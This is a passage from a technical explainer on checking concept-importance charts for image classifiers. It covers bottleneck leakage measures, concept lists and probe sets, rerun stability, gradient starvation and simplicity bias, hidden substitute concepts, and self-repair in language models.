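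V × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 if k is at least d

V is the largest variance of the activations in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

The result follows because each concept score is a known weighted sum of the activations. With d different sums, the final layer has d equations for d unknowns, so it can recover every activation and recompute the class score exactly. With k concepts, where k is less than d, it can recover only some directions, which on average contain k/d of the squared length of w. Using half as many concepts as activations therefore halves the bound.

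Real bottlenecks are often this large. The version of VLG-CBM that labels every picture has 535 concepts for the bird species, on top of a network with 512 activations. De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet model has 2,648 concepts on top of 2,048 activations. If the final layer could use all the concepts freely, it could match the original network almost regardless of what the concepts meant, so high accuracy would be no evidence that the names were right. A sparse final layer makes such a match much harder because it can't combine hundreds of concepts to reconstruct the activations.

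This kind of leakage flattens the distribution of importance across concepts. Suppose the original network's lemon score depended on a single direction for peel texture. A random bottleneck with 2,048 concepts could reproduce that score exactly, but each random vector would overlap slightly with the peel direction, so the chart would show many short bars. De Santis and colleagues describe real explanations in which the most important concepts contribute much less than all the others combined. A flat chart from a large, dense bottleneck therefore doesn't show that the original network lacks a dominant concept.

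### Measuring leakage

One leakage test needs no correct answers for the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built bottleneck models that sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. They generated the robots themselves, so they knew which body parts determined the type. After training, they rounded the models' concept predictions to "present" or "absent" and fed the rounded values back in.

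Rounding a prediction of 0.8 up to 1 doesn't change whether the model predicts that the concept is present. But when the concepts or their labels came from automated tools, rounding reduced accuracy about as much as replacing the predictions with the true values did. Using the true values reduced the basic bottleneck model's accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points on average. The models had been relying on information in the exact numbers. When the concepts came from the true rule, every type of model gained more accuracy from the true values than from its own rounded predictions.

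Rounding also removes real uncertainty, such as the difference between a clear stripe and a blurred one, so a small loss doesn't prove leakage. The analyst can investigate a dominant concept by rounding only its score. If many predictions for the class change, much of the concept's influence comes from differences between pictures whose scores round to the same yes-or-no answer.

If people have labelled the concepts, the analyst can measure leakage more directly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much the predicted concept reveals about the class with how much the true concept does. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is:

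CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(predicted concept i, class) − I(true concept i, class)] / H(class))

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the initial uncertainty about the class. If knowing whether the peel is really dimpled removes 30 percent of the uncertainty about the class, but knowing the model's score for dimpled peel removes 70 percent, CTL is 0.4. A companion score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, to detect a concept that carries information about other concepts.

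In one experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts accurately, the scores for one concept resembled the final answer more than they resembled the concept itself. A chart of such a model could show that concept as dominant even though the true rule treats both concepts equally.

Parisini and colleagues tested CTL on six synthetic datasets and two real ones, comparing it with the accuracy that models lost through leakage when true concept values replaced the predicted ones. CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant every time. For the oracle impurity score, an older measure, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score also indicated impurity in models that pass on only yes-or-no answers from separately trained concept detectors, which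 by construction have no leakage.

The standard CTL averages over all concepts, so one leaky concept among dozens of clean ones may barely change it. An analyst studying dominance should look at the dominant concept's own CTL.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage across the whole bottleneck. They rank the concepts by how strongly they correlate with the class, then train one simple classifier on the true labels of the least correlated concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information about the class that the true labels don't. They repeat the comparison as they add concepts one by one, and combine the differences in performance into a leakage score from 0 to 1.

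VLG-CBM scored 0.92 when it predicted gender from photographs of celebrities but 0.02 when it predicted bird species. The second figure seems to contradict De Santis and colleagues, who consider VLG-CBM effectively a black box on the same birds. The concept lists probably explain most of the difference. Debole and colleagues gave the model an expert list of 112 attributes, such as bill shapes and body colours, instead of having a language model write a list for each species. An attribute is harder to use as a stand-in for one species' name when many species share it.

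A low score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Label-free CBM scored 0.01 on the birds, although its concept predictions were far less accurate than those of a model trained on expert labels (0.25 against 0.91 on the same scale). It still identified the species almost as well as that model. The measure counts only the information that the predicted concepts add to the true ones, and the true attributes already provide a lot of information about the species. CTL has the same limitation, because a score named "white throat" that actually tracks another, equally informative feature would have a CTL of zero.

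### The list of concepts

A concept that isn't on the list can't have a bar, but its importance may show up in the bar of a related concept. Suppose a network's lemon score is 4 × yellow + 2 × wedge shape, and that the network ignores texture. Yellow and texture have a correlation of 0.8, wedge shape is unrelated to both, and all three have the same variance. The table shows the weights from a least-squares fit of the lemon score to the concepts on the list:

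| Concepts on the list | Yellow | Texture | Wedge shape | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Without yellow | – | 3.2 | 2 | 71% |

Without yellow, texture receives a weight of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, or 62 percent of the total. It looks dominant although the network doesn't use it. The drop in explained variation is a warning sign, so the analyst should always report how much of the class score the listed concepts account for. A good fit isn't conclusive, though, because leaving out yellow would barely reduce it if the correlation were 0.99.

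Missing concepts can be hard to notice in a bottleneck model, because the model can learn to encode the missing information in the concepts it does have, which is called leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed a large fraction of the concepts from five datasets and trained models with three levels of emphasis on concept accuracy. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 cases, and emphasising concept accuracy more strongly didn't reliably prevent it.

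Before building the model, they recommend testing whether the concept list is complete by training classifiers on the true concept labels. For the birds, such a classifier reached 100 percent accuracy with the full list and about 84 percent with the shortened one. If even a flexible classifier does badly on the true labels, the list is probably missing something the task requires.

Skirzyński and colleagues show that correcting the listed concepts can't make up for a missing one. In one version of their robot task, the concept list covered only six of ten foot shapes. When they gave the basic bottleneck model the true value of every listed concept, it classified 92 percent of the robots with familiar feet correctly but only 77 percent of those with unfamiliar feet. With a complete list, the figures were 93 and 91 percent. They didn't measure whether importance moved to other concepts, so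 the experiment shows that an incomplete list can lower accuracy, but not how it would distort a chart.

The wording of a list matters even if nothing is missing, because a broad concept can collect importance that a more detailed list would divide. De Santis and colleagues compare the explanations that different bottleneck models give for the same photographs. The shares below count only the concepts they list individually:

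| Photograph | Bottleneck model | Leading concept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great grey shrike | De Santis and colleagues | Black mask across eyes | 54% |
| Great grey shrike | Label-free CBM | Black cap and white "eyeline" | 38% |
| Bridegroom | De Santis and colleagues | Bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet | 43% |
| Bridegroom | Label-free CBM | A wedding | 83% |

The two models start from the same network for each photograph, but they differ in which picture has a dominant concept. In the bridegroom photograph, "a wedding" covers much of what the other model divides among the bride, the dress, the guests' clothes and a suit. Combining only the bride and wedding dress concepts would raise the 43 percent to 56. The models also differ in how they learn their concepts, so the list of concepts isn't the only possible cause. An analyst can isolate the list's effect by changing only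 the list.

The list of concepts depends on which language model names them. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, the names were more generic and repetitive, and the ImageNet list after merging had 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648.

### The probe images

Many methods learn their concepts from a separate collection of labelled pictures, called the probe dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained the same scene classifier using two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For the class "hockey arena", the ADE20k explanation included fitting concepts such as an ice rink, while the Pascal explanation was different. Since the classifier was the same, the difference came from the probe dataset.

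Part of this effect comes from the list, because each collection has labels for different things. But the mix of pictures can change the result even if the list stays the same. In the earlier watermark example, peel texture had 52 percent of the importance and the watermark had 13 percent, because only a tenth of the lemon pictures had the watermark. If 80 percent of them had it, the watermark would have 55 percent and peel texture 27 percent.

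Both results are correct, since each describes how the network behaves on a particular set of pictures. The analyst should say which pictures the figure describes, and ideally use pictures like those the network will see in practice. If possible, a second probe set should have the same concept labels, so that any change in the top share comes from the pictures and not from the list of concepts.

The quality of the concept labels can vary just as much. Debole and colleagues compared automatic labels with expert ones on three datasets. When Grounding DINO, the object detector that VLG-CBM uses, reported a concept, it was right 97 percent of the time in the bird pictures but only 18 percent of the time in computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. A detector that works well on one probe set may not work well on another.

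*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) takes some of this noise into account when estimating importance. The method treats each concept score as an uncertain estimate and fits the class score with a Bayesian linear model. The less certain a concept's scores are, the more strongly the model pulls that concept's weight towards zero. This makes a poorly detected concept less likely to appear dominant by chance. But it also means that a short bar can reflect poor detection rather than low importance, so the analyst should check the uncertainty too. The method can't account for a concept that isn't on the list.

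### Running the explanation again

Methods that extract concepts from activations can find different concepts each time they are run. Fel, Boutin and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the pictures and measured how much the concept vectors changed. On EfficientNetV2, another image classifier, this instability was 0.41 for principal component analysis, 0.17 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.07 for K-means.

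Principal component analysis can be unstable when two directions explain nearly the same amount of variation, because a small change in the pictures can then rotate both of them. Non-negative matrix factorisation can be unstable because it can reach different solutions from different starting values. K-means was by far the most stable of the three but had the largest reconstruction error in the ResNet50 test described earlier, so a method can reliably find the same concepts and still miss much of what the network represents.

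Before comparing importance shares between runs, the analyst has to match the concepts, for example by pairing the most similar vectors. If the leading concept has no close match in the next run, its share isn't a stable property of the class. If it has a match but its share changes a lot, its importance is unstable even though the concept is stable.

The analyst can use the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of pictures. This means drawing a new sample of the same size from the class's pictures, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the importance shares. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the top share's values give an interval for it.

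In the watermark example, a bootstrap sample of 100 pictures will usually contain 5 to 16 watermarked ones. This gives an interval of about 48 to 56 percent for peel texture, so we can't conclude that peel texture is dominant. With 1,000 pictures in the same proportions, the interval would be about 51 to 53 percent, and the claim would be much safer.

The analyst should track each named concept's share across all the samples, as well as the largest share in each sample, because the largest share can look stable while the leading concept changes. If peel texture and dimpled skin are near-copies, for example, a sparse final layer might give 60 percent to one of them in half of the samples and to the other in the rest. The largest share would always be 60 percent, but each concept's share would jump between 0 and 60 percent. That pattern is a sign that the analyst should merge the two concepts.

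Resampling pictures while keeping everything else fixed captures only part of the uncertainty. To capture the rest, the analyst has to repeat the extraction or refit the final layer for each sample, and repeat the labelling at least a few times if a model produced the labels. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the concept weights are stable, because two models can be equally accurate while giving different weights to the same concepts. De Santis and colleagues report that their ImageNet accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across three runs, but those runs also used the same concept labels.

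### A sequence of checks

The first check below can rule out the whole explanation. The random-word test applies only to bottleneck models, while the others also work for concepts extracted from a trained network.

1. **Random concepts.** Rebuild the bottleneck with meaningless names and the same labelling procedure. If it is as accurate and as concentrated as before, stop and fix the labelling, because the remaining checks can't rescue the concept names.
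2. **Merged duplicates.** Combine concepts whose scores rise and fall together, and recalculate the shares. For a sparse final layer, also refit it with a weaker penalty and a lower α.
3. **Another list.** Add plausible concepts that are related to the leading one, such as "yellow" for peel texture, and try both broader and narrower wording. Check how much of the class score each list explains.
4. **Another probe set.** Use pictures from a different source with the same concept labels. If the top share changes, compare how often each concept appears in the two sets.
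5. **Reruns.** Repeat the extraction or fitting on resampled pictures, match the concepts between runs, and report an interval for the leading concept's share. If the interval includes 50 percent, describe the concept as the most important one found, not as dominant.

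## Why a trained classifier may rely on one concept for a class

If peel texture still accounts for 60 percent of the importance for "lemon" after these checks, the network itself probably relies on it that heavily. The cause may be the training images, the way networks learn from them, or both.

### When one property really does separate the class

A classifier may rely on one concept for the harmless reason that the class has one clear distinguishing mark. If it has to sort horses, donkeys and zebras, stripes are enough to identify the zebras. An explanation that divided the importance for "zebra" among legs, manes and grass would be more worrying than one that assigned most of it to stripes.

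Whether such a property is a good basis for the decision depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is the relevant evidence and the bird's appearance is the distraction.

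The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data was collected. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds, so the background will also predict the label in most new photographs, and ordinary test accuracy won't reveal that a network relies on it. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures will usually stop predicting the label when the pictures come from someone else.

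Training doesn't discourage either kind of shortcut. The network receives pictures and labels, but no information about which property makes a bird a waterbird, so it can learn to use any property that predicts the label.

### How a fast-learned feature holds back the others

Research on training usually uses the word "features" for the predictive properties of an input. Several features often predict the same label. A network could in principle use all of them, but it may not, and one reason is gradient starvation.

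A network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of error. With two classes, the usual loss for one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Here m is the margin, which is the network's score in favour of the correct class. The strength of the example's pull on the weights is proportional to:

gradient weight = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

Before training, the margin m is about 0 and the gradient weight is 0.5. Once m reaches 4, the gradient weight is 0.018, so the example has about 28 times less effect on training. This happens whichever feature raised the margin, so if colour alone has made the network confident about a picture, that picture provides almost no signal for learning texture.

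Suppose yellow and dimpled texture both match the label in every picture, but the signal for yellow is three times as strong. During training, a linear classifier that starts with both weights at zero will increase each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the weight for yellow is always three times as large. Each feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its strength. Yellow therefore contributes nine times as much as texture, or 90 percent of the margin.

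Texture alone would eventually raise the margin to 4. In the same training time, texture and yellow together raise it to about 6.3, but texture contributes only 0.63 of that. Texture is equally reliable in both cases, but the classifier learns much less of it in the second because yellow is also present.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect by what happens at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j:

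dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Here zⱼ* is the final response to feature j and sᵢ is the strength of feature i. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the stronger of two features starves the weaker one. The proof is for two-class classification with an idealised, extremely wide network whose output changes almost linearly with its weights.

The two features also have to occur in the same examples. If they occur in separate examples, the network learns them independently. Pictures without the leading feature keep a large gradient weight, so they continue to train the other features. A few hundred unripe green lemons in the training set could preserve the network's use of texture.

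In one of the paper's experiments, a small change to the data caused starvation. A network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position of the points. After a slight shift made the groups separable by a straight line, it used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not change this.

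Starvation can also help. If new data has the same dominant feature as the training data, ignoring the weaker features may prevent overfitting.

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured the fading signal directly by tracking gradient sizes in models that combine several types of data about items in a graph. The part that handled images received large gradients early in training, but these faded as the dominant data type reduced the shared loss. Adding a training objective for the separate data types kept the gradients from fading. This supports the mechanism, but a data type is much broader than a concept, so the result doesn't show how often the mechanism produces a dominant concept.

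The term is also used, less precisely, for language models. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that syntactic features mask semantic ones because the loss curves more steeply in the syntactic directions, so gradient descent makes faster progress there. That would delay learning of the semantic features even if no example's gradient weight had fallen. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) claims that training is used up on frequent, easy words before a model learns the rare ones that matter, but supports this with an argument and citations of earlier work, not an experiment.

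### Why the simplest feature often wins

Gradient starvation explains how a dominant feature stays dominant. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules first or exclusively, addresses which feature becomes dominant.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure each feature's simplicity by the number of cut-offs a classifier needs to separate the two classes. A simple feature needs only one, but a more complex feature, along which the classes alternate in bands, needs several.

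Randomising one group of features at a time shows which features a trained network uses. This method replaces the group's values in each test example with those of another example drawn at random, so the values stay realistic but are no longer related to the label. If performance drops to chance, the network depends on that group, and if performance doesn't change, the network doesn't use it.

In the most extreme test, one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The measure was AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Randomising all 249 complex features left the AUC at 1.0, but randomising the simple one cut it to 0.5. The networks could learn complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one from the training data.

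Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. ResNet50 and three other image classifiers used only the digit, although one of the four could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 percent accuracy from the photographs alone. A concept chart for such a network should show one bar near 100 percent. The chart would be accurate, but it would not show that the vehicle predicted the label nearly as well as the digit.

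The bias can even lead a network to use a less predictive feature. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95 percent of the time, while every complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95 percent of the test examples right.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove part of this result in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They consider data in which a straight boundary can separate the classes along exactly one feature, and the features are independent of each other within each class. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer will use only that feature, however many complex ones are available.

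They also tested for the effect in real photographs, including the landbirds and waterbirds. For each network, they searched for a small part of the input information that determined the prediction by itself. When they combined this part of one picture with the rest of another, the output was nearly the same as for the first picture. A second network could still learn to classify accurately from the rest, so the first had left useful evidence unused. This shows that networks can rely on a small part of their input, but it doesn't show that one concept dominates, because that part may contain several concepts.

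### When the simple feature leaves something undecided

Simple features don't always keep a network from using complex ones. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) also joined digits to photographs, but paired each digit with two kinds of photograph. The digit 1, for example, came with either a car or a cat, and the label depended on the photograph. The digit alone therefore narrowed the label to two classes but didn't determine which was correct.

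The trained network worked in the same two stages. When Du tested it on new combinations, it classified 99.73 percent of the pictures with a 1 as either a car or a cat. It then used the photograph to choose the closer match, so it classified 99 percent of the pictures with a dog and a 1 as cats. Its use of the photograph within each pair scored 93.65, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

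This seems to contradict the result for the 95 percent feature, since both simple features left some labels undecided. The results probably differ because Shah and colleagues' feature determined the labels of 90 percent of the examples, while Du's digit left every picture undecided between two classes. Shah's networks were 98 to 100 percent accurate on the training data, which suggests that they memorised many of the remaining examples. With Du's digit, no picture's gradient weight could become small until the network had learned something from the photographs. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

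The digit 1 raises the scores for both "cat" and "car", so it may well have the tallest bar in both class charts, even though the photograph determines which of the two the classifier predicts.

The amount of training data may matter as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels:

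total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example due to the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a colour rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per picture, while a shape rule takes 5,000 bits and 0.1 extra bits per picture. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total for 2,000 pictures (2,000 against 5,200), but the shape rule needs fewer for 50,000 pictures (10,000 against 26,000). The totals are equal at 10,000 pictures.

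Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks, and report that networks switched between features as it predicts. More data does not always help, because with enough examples it becomes worthwhile to learn complicated cues that hold only in the settings where the data came from, such as a long list of watermarks.

### Large pretrained models

Most experiments so far used small networks or artificial data. Developers now often take a large network trained on millions of pictures and adapt it to a new task. Such a network probably already represents many useful features, but it is not yet known whether the adapted classifier uses them.

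Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid a texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often it matched the object's class. They left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. The networks included DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two widely used image models. In the test pictures, the texture always belonged to a different class from the object. The averages cover six pretrained networks and a baseline that used the raw pixels:

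| How often texture matched the class in training | Test pictures classified by object | Test pictures classified by texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

In these networks, reliance on the easy feature is a matter of degree. Even when texture predicted the correct class three times out of four, the classifiers followed the object more often than the texture. They mainly followed texture only when it predicted the class perfectly or almost perfectly. This fits Du's result better than the all-or-nothing pattern in Shah and colleagues' data.

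Pretrained features seem to give some protection, but only while they stay fixed. When Park and colleagues trained whole networks on pictures with a 75 percent match, the networks classified 74.7 percent of the test pictures by texture. These were different networks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The benefit of first training on pictures with an uninformative texture also didn't last. Networks trained this way classified 30.5 percent of the test pictures by object. That share fell to 4.7 percent after one further pass through pictures with a highly predictive texture, and to zero after 48 passes. An analyst who finds a dominant concept in an adapted model should therefore first check the pictures from the last stage of training.

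The strength of a given large model's simplicity bias is harder to determine. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), which studies versions of CLIP, notes that researchers had mostly applied the existing measures to small networks and simple inputs, and that the differences between large pretrained models can be subtle.

### Strong and weak shortcuts together

A class can have more than one shortcut. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a large pretrained vision model to several versions of the same photographs. One version showed only the objects, and others added the natural background, a watermark associated with the class, or both. They then tested the models on pictures with misleading backgrounds and watermarks.

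The model trained on objects alone did well overall. The one trained with backgrounds did worst, and the one trained with watermarks did better, so Zhao and colleagues call the background a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one. The model trained with both fell between these two, and the researchers conclude that the watermark made it rely less on the background.

The labels "strong" and "weak" depend on the test, however. In the main comparison, a standard model trained on watermarked pictures classified 98.0 percent of ordinary validation pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 77.1 percent on the test set with random backgrounds and 73.6 percent on the one with random watermarks. By that measure, randomizing the watermarks reduced accuracy at least as much as randomizing the backgrounds. With both changes together, accuracy was 74.2 percent, so the combined loss was much smaller than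 the sum of the separate losses.

A model that relies on both the background and a watermark for a class will probably have two raised bars, with a lower top share than if it relied on only one of them. The same two bars could mean that the model combines both shortcuts in every picture, or that it uses the background in some pictures and the watermark in others. Sorting the pictures by their leading concept distinguishes the two cases. Knowing about the weaker shortcut is also useful before retraining the model to remove the stronger one.

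### Classes with few training pictures

A class may have a short list of concepts simply because there are few pictures of it. In the skin-lesion model of De Santis and colleagues, "melanocytic nevus" (a common mole) had a richer set of concepts than "dermatofibroma" (a benign growth). They suggest this could be because there were far more pictures of melanocytic nevi.

Marty and colleagues' theory gives one reason to expect it, because a complicated rule pays for itself only with enough examples. But the explanation can also shorten the list. De Santis and colleagues gave rare classes more weight when they trained the original network, but the loss they describe for the final layer of the bottleneck model has no such weights. When that layer starts with no concepts and predicts each class at its average rate, the signal for adding a concept is:

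signal = π × (1 − π) × d

Here π is the fraction of training pictures that belong to the class, and d is the difference between the concept's average score inside and outside the class. For the same d, the signal is 0.25d for a class with half of the pictures and about 0.01d for a class with 1 percent of them. The sparsity penalty keeps a weight at zero unless the signal exceeds a threshold, which is the same for both classes. A concept therefore needs a d about 25 times larger to get a nonzero weight for the rare class than for the common one.

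The extraction step can have the same effect. De Santis and colleagues discard concepts that are active in very few pictures, as long as this barely changes the network's average loss. A rare class contributes little to that average, so its concepts are more easily discarded.

Neither effect proves that imbalance caused the difference here. Moles may vary more in appearance, and De Santis and colleagues consider the few concepts for dermatofibroma reasonable given the dermatological literature. An analyst could refit the final layer with equal numbers of pictures from each class. If the list for dermatofibroma grows, it was short at least partly because of how the final layer was fitted. If it doesn't, the analyst could retrain the network with fewer pictures of moles and see whether the list for moles shrinks.

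### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves different traces, though most of them are outside the class chart:

| Cause | What the analyst should see |
|---|---|
| One property separates the class | The concept predicts the class equally well in pictures from other sources |
| Gradient starvation | In saved copies of the network from different stages of training, other concepts stop growing once the leading one has made the predictions confident |
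| Simplicity bias | A small network can learn the leading concept easily, and other concepts predict the class as well or better |
| Strong and weak shortcuts | Two concepts have raised bars, and accuracy falls when either one points to the wrong class |
| Few training pictures | Rare classes throughout the model have short lists and high top shares |

A chart for a single class can't distinguish the first three causes, because each can produce one tall bar. It can't identify the last one either, which appears only when the analyst compares top shares across classes of different sizes. Two tall bars are a reason to suspect two shortcuts, but two sound concepts would look the same.

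The most useful extra test is to train a new classifier on the same pictures with the leading concept hidden. If the new classifier does badly, the original network had little else to rely on. If it does well, the original network left usable evidence unused, which points to gradient starvation or simplicity bias. These two are hard to separate because gradient starvation may be one way that simple features crowd out complex ones.

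A leading concept can be a sound feature even if a classifier could do well without it. Zebras have a distinctive body shape, so a classifier might recognize them without using their stripes, but stripes are still a sound feature to rely on.

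## Searching for mechanisms that a dominant concept hides

A class chart can pass all the earlier checks and still leave out much of how the network classifies lemons. There are four possible gaps, and each needs its own search. The chart averages over pictures that the network may handle in different ways. It may show no bar for a concept that the network would rely on if peel texture were missing. It covers only the concepts on its list. It also explains only the score for "lemon", although the decision depends on the scores for oranges and tennis balls too.

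### Different routes to the same class

The LENS Project website charts the ten most important concepts that a ResNet50 uses for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An importance of 30 percent means that the concept contributes 30 percent of the class score summed over all the pictures assigned to the class. This percentage doesn't show how the concept's contribution is distributed across the pictures. If all the pictures have the same class score, the concept could supply 30 percent of it in every picture, or all of it in three pictures out of ten and nothing in the others.

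Fel, Boutin and colleagues separate such cases with a strategic cluster graph. They first use integrated gradients to calculate the local importance of every concept in every picture, which gives each picture a list of importance values. An algorithm called UMAP then places the pictures on a plane so that those with similar lists tend to lie close together, and each picture is coloured by its most important concept. The network classifies neighbouring pictures for similar reasons, even if their activations differ in other ways.

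The graph for "espresso" has five groups. The largest is led by the coffee in the cup. The others are led by foam and bubbles, latte art, transparent cups, and the cup's handle, which the LENS Project labels a bias. For "zucchini", one group is led by the flower and another by the vegetable garden.

A group's reliability is the network's accuracy on that group. The pile of round yellow objects has a reliability of only 40 percent, but it leads fewer than 10 percent of lemon pictures. Peel texture leads 90 percent, and the pile shares the rest with two other concepts.

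A group this small can barely affect the class's overall accuracy, even when the network gets most of it wrong. Suppose that piles are the leading concept in 20 of 1,000 pictures, and that the network gets 12 of those 20 wrong and 49 of the other 980. Its overall accuracy is 93.9 percent, compared with 95 percent without the pile pictures.

The meaning of a low reliability depends on which pictures the analyst includes. A reliability of 40 percent among pictures that the network labels "lemon" means that most of the group aren't lemons, while the same figure among pictures of real lemons means that the network misses most of them. The analyst should calculate both. Neither figure proves that the concept causes the errors, because pictures of piles may be hard for other reasons, such as the small size of each fruit.

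UMAP can make a gradual change look like separate groups, and the distance between two far-apart groups means little. It is safer to use the UMAP plot for browsing and to form the groups from the original importance values. Before grouping, the analyst should divide each picture's values by the sum of their absolute values, or the groups may just separate pictures by class score.

Like prevalence, the colours don't show near ties, so the analyst should also calculate the top share and the equivalent number of concepts within each group. If peel texture has 60 percent of the importance for the class, it might have 75 percent in four-fifths of the pictures and none in the remaining fifth, which the network must classify in some other way.

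### Concepts that can replace each other

Grouping the pictures finds only routes that the network uses in at least some of them. A second route can go unnoticed if the first is always available.

Suppose that a class score is the larger of two numbers, max(A, B), where A comes from peel texture and B from the colour yellow. In one picture, A is 5 and B is 4, so the score is 5. The usual importance scores give very different results:

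| Importance score | A | B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Removing one concept at a time | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Shapley values, with zero meaning "absent" | 3 | 2 | 60% |

A small change in B has no effect on the score, so both gradient methods assign B a value of zero. Removing A lowers the score only from 5 to 4, because B then determines the score. The Shapley value averages what a concept adds alone and what it adds when the other is present, so A gets 3 (the average of 5 and 1) and B gets 2 (the average of 4 and 0).

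Three of the four methods make A look like the only concept that matters. The removal test results contain a clue to the contrary, but it is lost when the analyst converts them into shares. Removing a concept with "100 percent" of the importance lowered the class score by only a fifth. When concepts simply add up, removing one with a 60 percent share lowers the score by 60 percent, so a much smaller drop suggests that something else compensated for the removed concept.

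Removing both concepts loses all 5 points, while the losses from removing each one separately add up to 1. The difference of 4 is the amount that B can replace. For concepts that work only in combination, like the guitar strings and body described earlier, the separate losses add up to more than the joint loss.

To search for substitutes, the analyst removes the dominant concept, scores the others again and looks for any whose importance has grown. In the example, B's effect rises from 0 to 4. The analyst then removes concepts in pairs. Ten concepts form only 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, so the analyst can test every combination when the list is short.

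For a long list of concepts, the analyst can remove the top-scoring concept, rescore the rest, and repeat until the class score drops sharply. This also finds chains of substitutes. For example, if the class score is the largest of three concepts' contributions, 5, 4 and 3, removing the third concept has no effect until the other two are gone.

An analyst looking for hidden mechanisms has to search earlier than the layer just before the output, or change the picture itself. At the layer just before the output, removing a concept always changes the class score by exactly that concept's contribution. One feature can substitute for another only earlier, while the network computes the concept scores. For example, a direction that an analyst has named "peel texture" might respond to either dimples or yellow. However, Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that both concept extraction and importance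 estimates generally got better towards the end of a ResNet50, so searching at an earlier layer may give less reliable results.

### Backup mechanisms in language models

The best evidence that trained networks contain substitutes comes from language models, which predict the next word of a text. These models consist largely of attention heads, which move information between words, and ordinary neurons. Researchers remove one part and check whether other parts make up for the loss, an effect they call self-repair.

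In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other prompts, then measured how strongly each later layer supported the predicted word. In their examples, a later attention layer supported that word more strongly than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally reduce support for the word, also reduced it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

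An earlier theory was that backups are caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model had backups even though it was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several model families, using general text instead of factual prompts. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the loss caused by removing the head.

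Rescaling may account for 30 percent of the repair. Before predicting a word, these models divide the final activations by a measure of their size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so the remaining contributions grow. Suppose a word's score is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the remaining contributions grow by 2 percent. The score becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the model has changed what it does.

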